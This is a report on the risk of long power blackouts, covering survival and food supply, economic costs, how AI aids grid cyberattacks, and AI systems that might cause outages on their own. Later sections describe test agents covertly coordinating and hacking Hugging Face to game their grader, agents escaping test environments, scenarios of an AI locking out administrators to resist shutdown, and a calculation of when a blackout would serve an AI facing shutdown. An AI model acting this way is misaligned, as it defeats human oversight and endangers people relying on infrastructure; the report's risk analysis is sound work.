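Supporters of stronger protection against nuclear pulses often say that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of an attack. The figure became prominent at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2008. Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland congressman, described the plot of *One Second After*, a then unpublished novel by William Forstchen in which a pulse attack disables the country's infrastructure and 90% of the population dies within a year. He asked William Graham, chair of the EMP Commission, whether that was realistic.

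Graham replied that it was in the correct range. He acknowledged that no country of 300 million had ever lost its infrastructure, and suggested that a basically rural economy could support perhaps 30 million people. In 2014, James Woolsey and Peter Pry wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the commission had estimated up to 90%. But the commission never published a calculation that produces this number.

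Graham's comparison with a rural past is a poor way to estimate how many people could survive a long blackout. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but its farms could have fed more, since the population was growing fast and the country exported food. By 1920 it had 106 million people, nearly a third of today's population, with hardly any electricity on farms and little synthetic fertiliser. But farmers in 1920 had about 25 million horses and mules and knew how to work with them, which few Americans do now.

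Food stocks are a better test of whether people would starve. Just before the harvest, when stocks are lowest, the United States typically still has about 40 million tonnes of maize. At 3,600 kilocalories per kilogram, that would give every American 2,100 kilocalories a day for about 200 days. The diet would be miserable and lack important nutrients, but it would prevent most deaths from starvation for several months. A full harvest of about 380 million tonnes contains more than five times the calories the population needs in a year.

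Most of the grain is in the Midwest, so someone would have to move it. Feeding the whole country would take about 195,000 tonnes a day, or 7,800 lorries carrying 25 tonnes each. If each lorry made a 1,500-kilometre round trip, together they would burn less than 1% of the diesel the country normally uses. This looks physically possible, but it is much less certain that officials without telephones could organise it and keep roads and depots safe.

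The Americans most dependent on medical supplies are the roughly 550,000 on dialysis and 2 million with type 1 diabetes, who together make up about 0.8% of the population. Even if all of them died, hunger, thirst, disease and violence would have to kill almost everyone else to reach a death toll of 90%. During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, the city lost its electricity, heating, running water and nearly all its food in a severe winter, and by common estimates about a third of its people died.

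A year-long nationwide blackout could plausibly kill millions of people, and tens of millions of deaths can't be ruled out if food distribution broke down. But killing 90% of the population would require a near-total failure to distribute existing food, as well as a blackout of that length, which EPRI rejected in its study of a single explosion.

### Farming without industry

A worldwide loss of electricity would be harder to survive, because no country could count on imported fertiliser, fuel or machine parts. David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), has worked with colleagues for about a decade on this possibility, which they call loss of industry.

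Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect on harvests in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They used a generalised linear model, which relates the average yield in a place to a weighted sum of factors:

g(yield) = b0 + b1 × fertiliser + b2 × pesticides + b3 × machinery + …

Here g is a fixed mathematical transformation, and the weights b come from present differences between farming regions. The model also includes irrigation, soil and climate. The researchers then lowered the industrial inputs and calculated the resulting yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat.

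If governments ration the remaining fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, crop yields would fall by an estimated 15% to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop. Once stocks run out, the loss would be 35% to 48%. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because their farms now use fewer industrial inputs.

These numbers are probably optimistic for the first years. A farmer who has always worked without a tractor has suitable tools, seeds and skills, and the model in effect assumes that a farmer in Iowa whose tractor has just stopped has them too. It also predicts the yield per hectare, so the total harvest would fall further if people couldn't plant all the land. And it assumes a normal climate, which there might not be after a nuclear war.

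Even so, a loss of half the world's crops wouldn't have to starve half its people. Cassidy and colleagues, of the University of Minnesota, estimated in 2013 that people eat only 55% of the world's crop calories directly. Animals eat 36%, and the rest goes to biofuels and other industrial uses. If the fall of 35–48% applied to all crops, 52–65% of today's calories would remain, roughly what people eat directly now. If the American maize harvest fell by 75%, it would still contain about a third more calories than Americans need.

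Using crops this way would mean slaughtering most livestock before they ate the grain. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (2016), by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, also proposes wasting less food, planting more land, spreading wood ash as fertiliser and growing many more legumes, which take nitrogen from the air. People could farm with hand tools and draught animals. Some engines could run on gas from heated wood, as hundreds of thousands of European vehicles did during the Second World War.

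All this depends on people learning what to do before they eat their seed grain or their draught animals. Denkenberger therefore gives high priority to writing plans in advance and setting up backup radio systems to spread instructions. In 2021, he, Sandberg and colleagues argued that the first $30 million spent on such preparations would be extremely cost-effective. That estimate is weak, because many of its inputs came from one of the authors or from a poll of people at an effective altruism conference. But the case for cheap preparations doesn't depend on a precise estimate, since written plans and radios would also be useful in smaller disasters.

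Denkenberger's work makes a good case that farms could physically grow enough food, but it can't establish that people would share it. Distribution is the hardest part of the problem, and global averages don't show it. Some countries would have surplus grain and others almost none, and moving grain between them would require ships, ports and a government willing to export food during a famine.

### What a long blackout would cost

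Spain's main business association put the cost of the 2025 blackout at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual output. For longer outages, the usual benchmark is still *Business Blackout* (2015), a scenario published by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies in which malware damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million Americans without power. Some people get power back within a day, while others wait weeks. Estimated losses total $243 billion over five years and exceed $1 trillion in the most severe version, in which the malware damages 100 generators.

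These losses were about 1% and 6% of America's annual output at the time. The scenario was designed to help insurers estimate their exposure, so it assumes a level of damage and calculates the cost. It doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is. In 2025 Lloyd's estimated that an extreme solar storm could cost the world $2.4 trillion, also over five years.

Calculations like these mostly measure lost output and assume the economy goes back to working as before. They are least useful for the worst cases, where deaths would matter far more than lost sales. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. By that measure, the deaths of 1% of Americans would be a loss of more than $40 trillion, which is greater than the country's annual output.

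### What would make an outage global, and what outside aid can do

A cascading failure stops at the edge of its interconnection, so the grids of North America, continental Europe, China and India would fail at the same time only if something disabled each one separately.

An extreme solar storm could affect several continents within a day or so, but the currents it drives are usually strongest at high latitudes, so many tropical countries would probably keep their power. Nuclear pulses could cover more of the world only if someone exploded weapons over several continents. A cyberattack could cross borders through equipment that runs the same software, although differences between utilities would limit it. Moersdorf and colleagues add another possible cause, a severe pandemic in which too many workers stay away from power plants and repair crews.

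A national blackout could also harm countries that still have power. China and India make a large share of the world's medicines or their ingredients, and China makes much of the world's grid equipment. A long outage in either country would cause shortages elsewhere, much as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz shut fertiliser factories in Bangladesh. But countries with power could find substitutes and ration what they had, so the shortages would probably harm them much less than a blackout of their own.

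Outside aid makes the most difference where a small amount keeps many people alive. If 2 million Americans with type 1 diabetes each used half a millilitre of insulin a day, together they would need 1,000 litres a day. Even with packaging and cooling, one large cargo aircraft could carry enough for weeks, though getting it to patients would be harder. Foreign countries could also send radios, generators, transformer parts and engineers, or supply power across a working border connection. They couldn't send enough drinking water, because 335 million people need about a million tonnes a day at 3 litres each. Waterworks would therefore still need local power or fuel.

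## How much AI helps a human attacker

A blackout that killed millions of people would have to cover most of a country and last for months, and no hacker has come close to causing one. AI might bring such an attack within reach by doing work that now takes skilled people, such as finding flaws in software, writing attack code and managing many intrusions at once. Utilities can also use AI to find and fix the same flaws.

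### What a $100 billion attack would take

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, estimated that a cyberattack on the American grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cost $100 billion.

That is $1,000 per person, or about $6 per person-hour. The United States produces roughly $1,700 of output per person per week, so the estimate implies that the affected area would lose a little over half its output. Spain's 2025 blackout fits this quite well. It cost about 0.1% of annual output, or nine hours' worth, and the power was off for up to 16 hours. The cost per hour might rise in a longer outage, as stocks of fuel and food run out. Lloyd's estimated $243 billion for a similar number of people, but it counted losses over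 five years.

Even $100 billion is only a hundredth of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic proposed as the threshold for a global catastrophe.

Van der Merwe says the attack would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. The largest so far, in Ukraine in 2015, cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours:

100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

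225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours

The ratio is about 12,400, which is four orders of magnitude. With four people per customer, it falls to about 3,100, or three and a half orders of magnitude. But the average outage was probably shorter than six hours, which would raise the ratio again, so the claim is about right.

That factor of 12,400 is the product of about 440 for the number of people affected and 28 for the length of the outage. The factor of 440 is easier to reach than it seems, because a cascading failure can spread the outage to most of those people, as happened in 2003. No similar process makes an outage last longer, and utilities usually restore power within hours or days.

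GovAI analyses two ways attackers could overcome this. They could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a cascade and then sustain the blackout. Van der Merwe found no single technical obstacle that stops attackers on either path. They seem to be held back by a lack of operational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

The comparison with past attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because those attacks reflect what the attackers chose to do as well as what they could do. Nobody knows whether the hackers in Ukraine wanted a longer blackout than they caused.

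### Whether AI agents remove the coordination problem

If coordination is the constraint, AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) might remove it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes roughly this argument, describing AI programs that continuously search for weaknesses, adapt to defences and coordinate attacks on many targets at once, so that individuals could cause disruptions that previously required a government.

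Hackers had automated part of a grid attack before modern AI. According to Dragos' *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, the final stage of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid took 20 people 45 minutes, and the malware the same hackers built for 2016 could do it in 45 seconds. Yet the 2016 blackout was smaller and shorter. The hackers had automated the switching, but most of the effort in an attack goes into preparation. CyOTE (2025), an American programme that studies early signs of attacks on industrial systems, traces the groundwork for the 2015 attack to May 2014, 19 months before the blackout.

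AI agents could do much of that preparation. Suppose a specialist needs three months to study one site. A hundred sites would take 25 years of work. A state could assign 25 specialists to it for a year, but a small group could not. With enough computing power, a thousand copies of a capable AI model could study all the sites in parallel. The attacker wouldn't have to recruit or train specialists, or risk one of them going to the police.

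However, more agents don't make every part of the problem easier. Each additional intrusion brings another chance of discovery, and one discovery can lead the authorities to warn every utility. If d is the chance that defenders notice an intrusion at any one site, and the sites are independent, then

chance that nobody notices = (1 − d)^n

where n is the number of sites. With 100 sites and a 1% chance of discovery at each, the attackers stay hidden 37% of the time. With a 5% chance at each, they stay hidden only 0.6% of the time. AI could lower d by being more careful than people, or raise it by leaving the same traces everywhere.

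Attackers also need to know how each site behaves, and some of that information exists only on paper, in local settings or in the memories of staff. A state can buy the same equipment and rehearse the attack on a replica, but a small group usually can't. AI agents would help less with these problems than with the shortage of specialists.

Attackers can already reach many weakly protected sites at once. Sentinel, a newsletter on global risks, reported that a coordinated cyberattack in July 2026 affected community water systems in at least seven American states and targeted at least 30 facilities in Minnesota over two days. American officials were investigating whether Iran was responsible, and the newsletter didn't mention any use of AI. Small waterworks are probably much easier targets than high-voltage substations, and disrupting thirty sites for a day doesn't show that an attacker could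 keep them out of service for a week.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Insiders at AI companies reportedly expect a major AI disaster within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack, possibly one that cuts off power or water. They know the newest models well, but most are not experts on power grids.

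AI agents seem likely to weaken the coordination constraint well before they remove it. States would probably benefit first, because they already have test equipment and, in some cases, access to utilities' networks, whereas a small group would need AI to replace a whole organisation.

### How AI models perform in tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built two simulated networks for models to attack. One represents a company's office network, and a full attack on it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 14 hours. The other represents an industrial control system, and a full attack requires seven steps.

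In March 2026 the institute published results for seven models released over the previous 18 months. Given the same amount of computing, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the office network, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8. The best single run used more computing and completed 22 steps. On the industrial network, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

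Newer models soon did much better. In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole office network in three of ten attempts. In May it reported that a later version had completed both networks, succeeding on the industrial one in three of ten attempts.

These tests are easier than a real attack because no defenders respond and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Each test also involves only one network, whereas the $100 billion attack requires access to dozens to hundreds. A model that succeeded at 30% of sites would get into about 30 out of 100, but the attackers couldn't choose which 30. That might be enough to cause many local outages, but not to carry out a plan that depends on particular substations failing together.

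AI companies use their own tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber capability. Under the 2025 version, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

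This is the company's judgement about computer systems in general, and Astra hasn't shown that it can black out a region. But the judgement suggests that AI can now supply one of the scarcest skills in such an attack, breaking into hardened networks. OpenAI restricts Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) found that investigators who got past the safeguards of widely used chatbots could get help planning attacks, though there were too few trials for statistical significance.

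Restrictions by American companies will also help only for a limited time, because states with their own models won't need to get past anyone else's safeguards. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China already has models with similar cyber capabilities or will develop them within about a year.

### What attackers already do with AI

On 19 August 2026, five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that hackers were using AI-written scripts against industrial controllers in the United States. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), says the hackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. According to NSA (2026), the targeted sectors include energy generation and distribution.

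The agencies thought the hackers were probably exploring these systems and improving their methods so that they could disrupt critical infrastructure later. They didn't name the hackers or describe any outage. They wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack tools for industrial systems, but gave no figures.

This is the clearest official evidence so far that attackers use AI against the kind of equipment that runs a grid, but the equipment they targeted was weakly protected. The hackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, and relied on known flaws and poor passwords. An owner can prevent most of these attacks by taking the controller off the internet, installing existing updates and setting a proper password. AI seems to have made an easy kind of attack easier, but the advisory doesn't show that it has helped attackers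 break into the well-separated control systems of a large utility.

If AI can use public documents to write an attack tool for each type of controller, unusual or varied equipment will protect utilities less.

Security companies report that attackers are using AI more. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI than a year earlier, according to POWER's *Project Glasswing*. CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, and part of the rise may reflect better detection of AI use. The figure also covers every kind of attack, most of them unrelated to power grids.

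### Estimating the risk of smaller attacks

A group of researchers has tried to put numbers on how much AI helps attackers, including in attacks on electric utilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models, each for a different kind of attacker and target. In outline, each estimates

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

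The researchers asked cybersecurity experts, and language models playing the part of experts, how these quantities would change as AI improved. For both groups, they measured AI's abilities by scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They then ran thousands of random simulations to combine the answers into a range of possible outcomes, and compared the results with a baseline.

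One modelled attack on a mid-sized American distribution utility with about 500,000 customers cuts off power to tens of thousands of them for hours or days. In another scenario, attackers prepare to disrupt a larger part of the grid during an international crisis, and about a million customers lose power.

The researchers found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and put more targets within reach, but they stressed that their estimates are very uncertain. Because the models multiply four quantities, AI could matter a lot even if it isn't decisive at any one stage. If it raised each quantity by half, expected harm would be about five times as high. But the errors multiply too. If each quantity could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of nine, which is larger than the effect the researchers want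 to measure.

Language models' answers aren't independent of the experts' views, since the models learned from much the same writing as the experts. Scores on hacking tasks are also weak evidence of whether an AI can work undetected in a utility for months. The newest models solve nearly all of the Cybench hacking benchmark, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

Both grid scenarios are far smaller than the $100 billion attack. If a million customers represent 2.5 million people, a one-day outage affecting them would total 60 million person-hours, about 1/280 of 16.8 billion person-hours. AI is likely to increase the risk of outages like this first, because the attacker has to hit fewer targets and doesn't need a long campaign to stop repairs.

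#### The case for a $10 billion threshold

Van der Merwe therefore thinks the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards against it. Any AI that let low-skilled people carry it out would probably also create worse dangers in other fields, so warning signs should appear there first. He suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage, which look qualitatively easier, may be more useful thresholds.

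At $6 per person-hour without power, $10 billion of damage corresponds to about 1.7 billion person-hours, or 50 million people without power for a day and a half. That is close to the 2003 blackout in both size and cost. An attacker could therefore do $10 billion of damage with one very large cascade and a normal recovery, without keeping the power off for a week. Attackers have caused losses of this size before, though not through a grid. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* puts the damage from NotPetya, a self-spreading program released in 2017, at about $10 billion.

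The lower threshold looks better because developers would reach it earlier and could test for it more realistically. But they can't measure dollars of damage in a laboratory, so they would need to decide which abilities make a $10 billion attack feasible. If coordination is the main constraint, tests should measure how well a model runs many intrusions at once. Most published tests, including those on the British simulated networks, measure success against one target at a time.

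Van der Merwe's argument also depends on other warnings working. If a developer failed to test for the worse dangers, or tested for them but released the model anyway, the grid would lose that protection too. His conclusion is about safeguards on AI models, so it is no reason for utilities to postpone practising a black start or buying spare transformers, which would help after any large blackout.

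*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment arguing that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year worldwide, which the survey treated as a catastrophic economic loss. That may be true of the total, but thousands of thefts and frauds spread over a year don't stop the water supply as a single blackout can. John Halstead, another GovAI researcher, said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that his team was relatively calm about the risk, partly because past damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big". Low damage in the past is reassuring about ordinary years, but it doesn't rule out a rare event much larger than any before it.

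### How much AI helps utilities

Defenders can also search for flaws before an attacker does. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which twelve large technology companies use its most capable model at the time to find and repair flaws in important software. POWER reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system used in many firewalls. Utilities use much of this software, so they benefit from the repairs even if they don't use the AI themselves.

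The benefit reaches control systems slowly. A utility has to test an update before installing it, because a faulty one could cause an outage, and some equipment has to stop during installation. NERC's rules give utilities 35 days to evaluate a new security update for important grid computers, and another 35 to install it or make a plan to reduce the risk. Some old controllers can't receive updates at all.

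If companies publish flaws at a steady rate, then

average number of open flaws = flaws published per day × days until the update is in place

Suppose one relevant flaw in a utility's systems is published each month, and the utility takes 70 days to install each update. It has about two known, unpatched flaws at any time. If AI raises the number of published flaws tenfold and the utility works no faster, it has about 23. Attackers can use each update to locate the flaw it fixes, and AI can help them turn that information into an attack within hours. Faster discovery may therefore help attackers in the short run, even if it leaves the software much safer once most of the old flaws are fixed.

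The speed of an intrusion also matters. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reports that the fastest AI-assisted attackers start stealing data 25 minutes after they get in, while the average company takes days to notice an intrusion. Amazon says an AI system cut the time its engineers need to analyse security records from six hours to seven minutes. Both companies sell such tools and have large security teams, so a small utility probably won't get the same results. Learning how to disrupt a substation takes much longer than stealing data, so utilities may have more than 25 minutes to respond.

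Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, have built a detector that might suit small utilities. It runs on a single cheap circuit board and checks for both cyberattacks and physical faults, according to Green Prophet's *How artificial intelligence can stop grid cyber-attacks and over-load* (2025). The researchers have installed it at a New Mexico utility's test site. It could help staff recognise sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault, which staff at the smaller Polish heat-and-power plant failed to do in 2025.

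False alarms could limit a detector's usefulness. If a detector checks its readings once a minute and is wrong once in 10,000 checks, it gives about one false alarm a week. A utility with 100 detectors would have to investigate about 14 false alarms a day. Staff who face that many may start to ignore them, especially at a utility with only one IT worker.

Small organisations still have the most to gain from AI, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), because it can partly replace the expertise and money they lack. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a central channel for infrastructure operators, federal agencies and AI companies to share information about flaws, and directing agencies to help local utilities get AI security tools. The American Public Power Association has also started a programme, with money from the Department of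 Energy, to assess and improve its members' security (S&P Global). These measures don't pay for enough staff to install the updates, and that shortage may be the harder problem.

Utilities could also make themselves easier to attack and slower to recover by replacing human operators with AI. According to the same analysis of offence and defence, operators are a barrier that attackers can't hack directly, and they keep services going during and after an attack. Attackers can often trick AI systems, though an AI that only warns staff carries less risk than one that opens breakers itself.

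### Deterrence and the attackers it doesn't stop

States may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack. GovAI argues that it is unclear how making the attack easier for the most capable states would affect the risk, because outside a war, fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, said the United States would respond to an attack and was "not going to respond necessarily only in cyberspace", according to Axios' *The Big One* (2026).

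Deterrence doesn't rule out smaller attacks. In one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the attackers want to cause billions of dollars in losses and damage public confidence without doing so much harm that retaliation becomes certain. A government that thinks this way might use AI to control the size of an attack more precisely, but it couldn't be sure this would work, because nobody can predict exactly where a cascading failure will stop.

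AI could also weaken deterrence by making attacks harder to trace. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a government might attack if it thought it would never be identified. That seems more plausible for a brief outage than for a week-long national blackout, which investigators would have strong reason to pursue for years. The victim might also retaliate without waiting for proof.

Deterrence is weaker in a war, which is when China would be most likely to use Volt Typhoon's access. AI could make an attack on the grid more reliable, which might tempt a government to attack early in a conflict, before the other side disconnects its control systems.

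The former officials and other experts who spoke to Axios tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried about a world in which AI both carries out cyberattacks and detects them, while people make decisions based on its output. An ordinary grid fault during a crisis could then look like the start of a war. A president might have only hours to determine the cause, which took investigators months in the case of the Iberian blackout.

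*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that terrorist groups could be more willing than states to attack critical infrastructure, because they are harder to hold accountable and have less to fear. They also have much less skill, so AI could multiply their chance of success by more. Suppose AI didn't change anyone's willingness to attack. If it raised a state's chance of success from 50% to 75%, the risk from that state would rise by half. If it raised a terrorist group's chance from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the risk from that group would rise a hundredfold, though any single attempt would still almost certainly fail.

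The strongest reason to restrict access to the most capable models is therefore the threat from groups that nobody can deter. These groups depend on tools built by others, whereas a major state can train its own models. But a group with limited skills would still have to solve the problems of discovery, testing and timing at many sites before it could cause a national blackout. Arsonists and gunmen have already cut power to tens of thousands of customers without AI. AI would probably help such people cause more outages of that size long before it let them black out a country for a week.

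## AI systems that disrupt power without a human attacker

An AI system could also cause a blackout that no human planned. It might make a mistake while helping to run a grid, disrupt real equipment while working on another task, or cut the power deliberately to pursue its own goal. Mistakes seem the most likely cause because utilities already use AI, though they have so far given it little authority.

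### Mistakes by AI that helps run a grid

Utilities use AI to detect faults, forecast demand and generation, and work out how best to run their equipment, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study. Most of these systems only advise. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI to plan and manage their assets, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions.

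A few AI systems can act on the grid. Entergy Louisiana, a utility, uses one that predicts from smart meter data which local transformers will fail and can reroute power automatically. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and 48,000 minutes of interruption, or about an hour and a half per outage. A mistake would probably cause an outage of similar size. Some utilities in wildfire areas use AI to spot dangerous conditions near power lines, and may switch off a line in response to an alert. A false alarm could cut off customers, and a missed hazard could let a fire start.

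A bad forecast could affect a larger area if neighbouring grid operators used the same model. Suppose five operators each misjudge the next day's demand by about 500 megawatts. If their errors are independent, some cancel out, and the combined error is typically about 1,100 megawatts. If they all use a model trained on milder winters, they could all underestimate demand and be short by about 2,500 megawatts in total. Reserves would often cover this, and if they didn't, operators could shed load before the grid collapsed.

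Even an AI system that only advises operators could contribute to a cascading blackout. In 2003 an ordinary software failure disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, and the operators missed their chance to relieve the overloaded lines. An AI monitor that wrongly showed a healthy grid could have the same effect.

Stewart and colleagues warn that a poorly trained or manipulated control system could push a grid past its safe limits. Engineers can train such systems on a simulated grid, but good simulations are hard to build. CSIS adds that operators can't easily check how an AI system reached its recommendation, and that combining two such complex systems could create new kinds of failure.

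For high-consequence actions, such as automated protection, Stewart and colleagues suggest keeping a fallback and manual control. In one design, an AI system proposes an action and a conventional calculation checks that it obeys the physical limits. The check would stop the AI from overloading a line, but it wouldn't help if it and the AI relied on the same false sensor readings. Stewart and colleagues also worry that people will understand the grid less as AI takes over more of the work. That would make manual operation harder, and manual operation did the most to shorten the outages in Ukraine.

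### What the disaster scenarios assume

In published scenarios, AI has far more authority than it has today. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 had enough detail for a cost estimate, and two of those involved critical infrastructure.

The researchers sort these events by how severe and how hard to stop they are. A "deviation" costs less than about $1.4 billion, "strict" loss of control means human extinction, and "bounded" loss of control covers the events in between. Both infrastructure scenarios count as bounded. The researchers estimate the cost of each scenario but not its likelihood.

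In one scenario, American utilities hand control of the grid to AI systems that turn out to optimise for the wrong goal and cause widespread blackouts to balance supply and demand. Stix and colleagues assume that 5–15% of demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. The two together use about 7 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so the shortfall would be roughly 90 to 260 billion kilowatt-hours. GovAI's estimate for a $100 billion cyberattack implies a cost of about $4 per kilowatt-hour, so the loss would be between $350 billion and $1 trillion.

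If operators spread the cuts evenly, each customer would lose power for 1.2 to 3.6 hours a day. That would be expensive but much easier to survive than a continuous blackout, and parts of Ukraine have lived with far longer cuts. The least convincing assumption is that the cuts would last three months, because operators would see the AI cutting off customers and would have weeks to disconnect it or go back to running the grid by hand.

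The other scenario, called "CyberChain Reaction", begins with an AI system that protects computer networks across many industries. The system treats human delays as a risk and shutdown attempts as threats, so it locks administrators out. Operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically, and the AI is hard to remove because it has spread into firmware and backups.

Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at $13.3 trillion, the average of two figures they get by scaling up hurricane damage to the whole United States. Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, equal to 87% of the island's annual output. The same share of American output is $25.4 trillion. Scaling up the damage from Hurricane Sandy, which affected 22 million people in New York and New Jersey, gives $1.28 trillion.

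The result depends heavily on how one averages two numbers that differ by a factor of 20. The geometric mean, which gives both equal weight in proportional terms, is $5.7 trillion. This is below the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe, while the researchers' figure is above it. The estimate may be too high because hurricanes also destroy homes and roads, which a software failure would mostly leave intact. But Puerto Rico had help from the mainland, and a country that had lost its own ports and hospitals might get proportionally less. The estimate supports only the rough conclusion that such an event could cost trillions of dollars if it happened as described.

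### Agents that go beyond their task

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Center for AI Safety, which summarised two reports on the incident, about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They wanted information about the automatic grader that scored their work, so that they could trick it. Some recognised that the testers had not intended the attack, but none alerted a person.

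Anthropic then discovered that its own agents had hacked into companies from test environments that should have been secure. An agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute tried to upload malicious code to a software project, but a student in Texas caught it. None of these reports describes a power outage. A British power plant shut down in the same month, but the suspects in that separate case are Iranian hackers.

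The Hugging Face attack is still relevant to the grid because GovAI thinks a lack of coordination holds back large attacks. Without a person directing them, the agents divided the work into eight parts, and one agent assigned tasks to others. But they were attacking one technology company, not many different substations, and some got in each other's way.

An agent could most easily reach the grid by accident during a test of its hacking skill. Some of these tests now use simulated industrial networks, and an agent with an unnoticed internet connection might attack a real controller instead of a simulated one. This would probably stop a small plant or waterworks until staff reset it. A longer outage would be more likely if the repairs interfered with the agent's task, because the agent might then obstruct them.

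Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access its task requires, and considering in advance everything it could do with that access. Limiting access works even if nobody knows how the system will behave, because an agent with no route to a control network can't open a breaker.

### Why an AI might avoid a blackout

A capable AI system with goals of its own would have a strong reason to keep the power on, because it would probably stop working if it destroyed the grid. Its chips need electricity and cooling, and people maintain the power plants, the data centres and the factories that make new chips.

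This constraint is serious because AI uses so much electricity. CSIS forecasts that American data centres' demand will grow from 4 gigawatts to 84 by 2030. The 4-gigawatt figure probably covers only AI data centres, since demand from data centres in northern Virginia alone fell by 3.8 gigawatts in July 2026. Data centres typically store enough diesel for one to two days. Running 84 gigawatts on diesel would take about 540 million litres a day, more than 80% of the diesel and heating oil that the United States normally uses. AI on anything like today's scale could therefore keep running for only a few days in a national blackout.

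In a 2025 study, RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. The researchers concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but that diseases or very powerful greenhouse gases could conceivably kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, summarised the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

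To cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control the necessary physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding its plans. It would also have to keep operating without people to hunt down the last survivors after society collapsed. According to The Sociable, the study found that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, but could cause considerable devastation if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

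RAND didn't examine blackouts as a means of extinction. They would be a poor means, because people lived without electricity for nearly all of history. But an AI could kill many millions of people without meeting RAND's conditions for killing everyone.

### How an AI could gain from one anyway

An AI might threaten a blackout instead of causing one. It would need lasting access to many sites and a way to prove it, perhaps by causing a small outage. But a demonstration would also prompt utilities to look for the intruder and disconnect their control systems, which could quickly weaken the threat. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied that an AI already in control could force people to do its work and would have no need to hurry. That is a fair objection to RAND's argument about extinction, but it assumes that people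 have already lost control, in which case the AI would have little reason to damage the grid.

The incentive to wait also depends on how likely the AI expects it is to achieve its goal without causing a blackout. Suppose it has a 40% chance if it waits. A blackout would raise this to 60% if the AI survived, but it has only a 50% chance of surviving, so its overall chance would fall to 30% and it would do better to wait. If people were about to shut it down and waiting gave it only a 5% chance, the same blackout would improve its chances.

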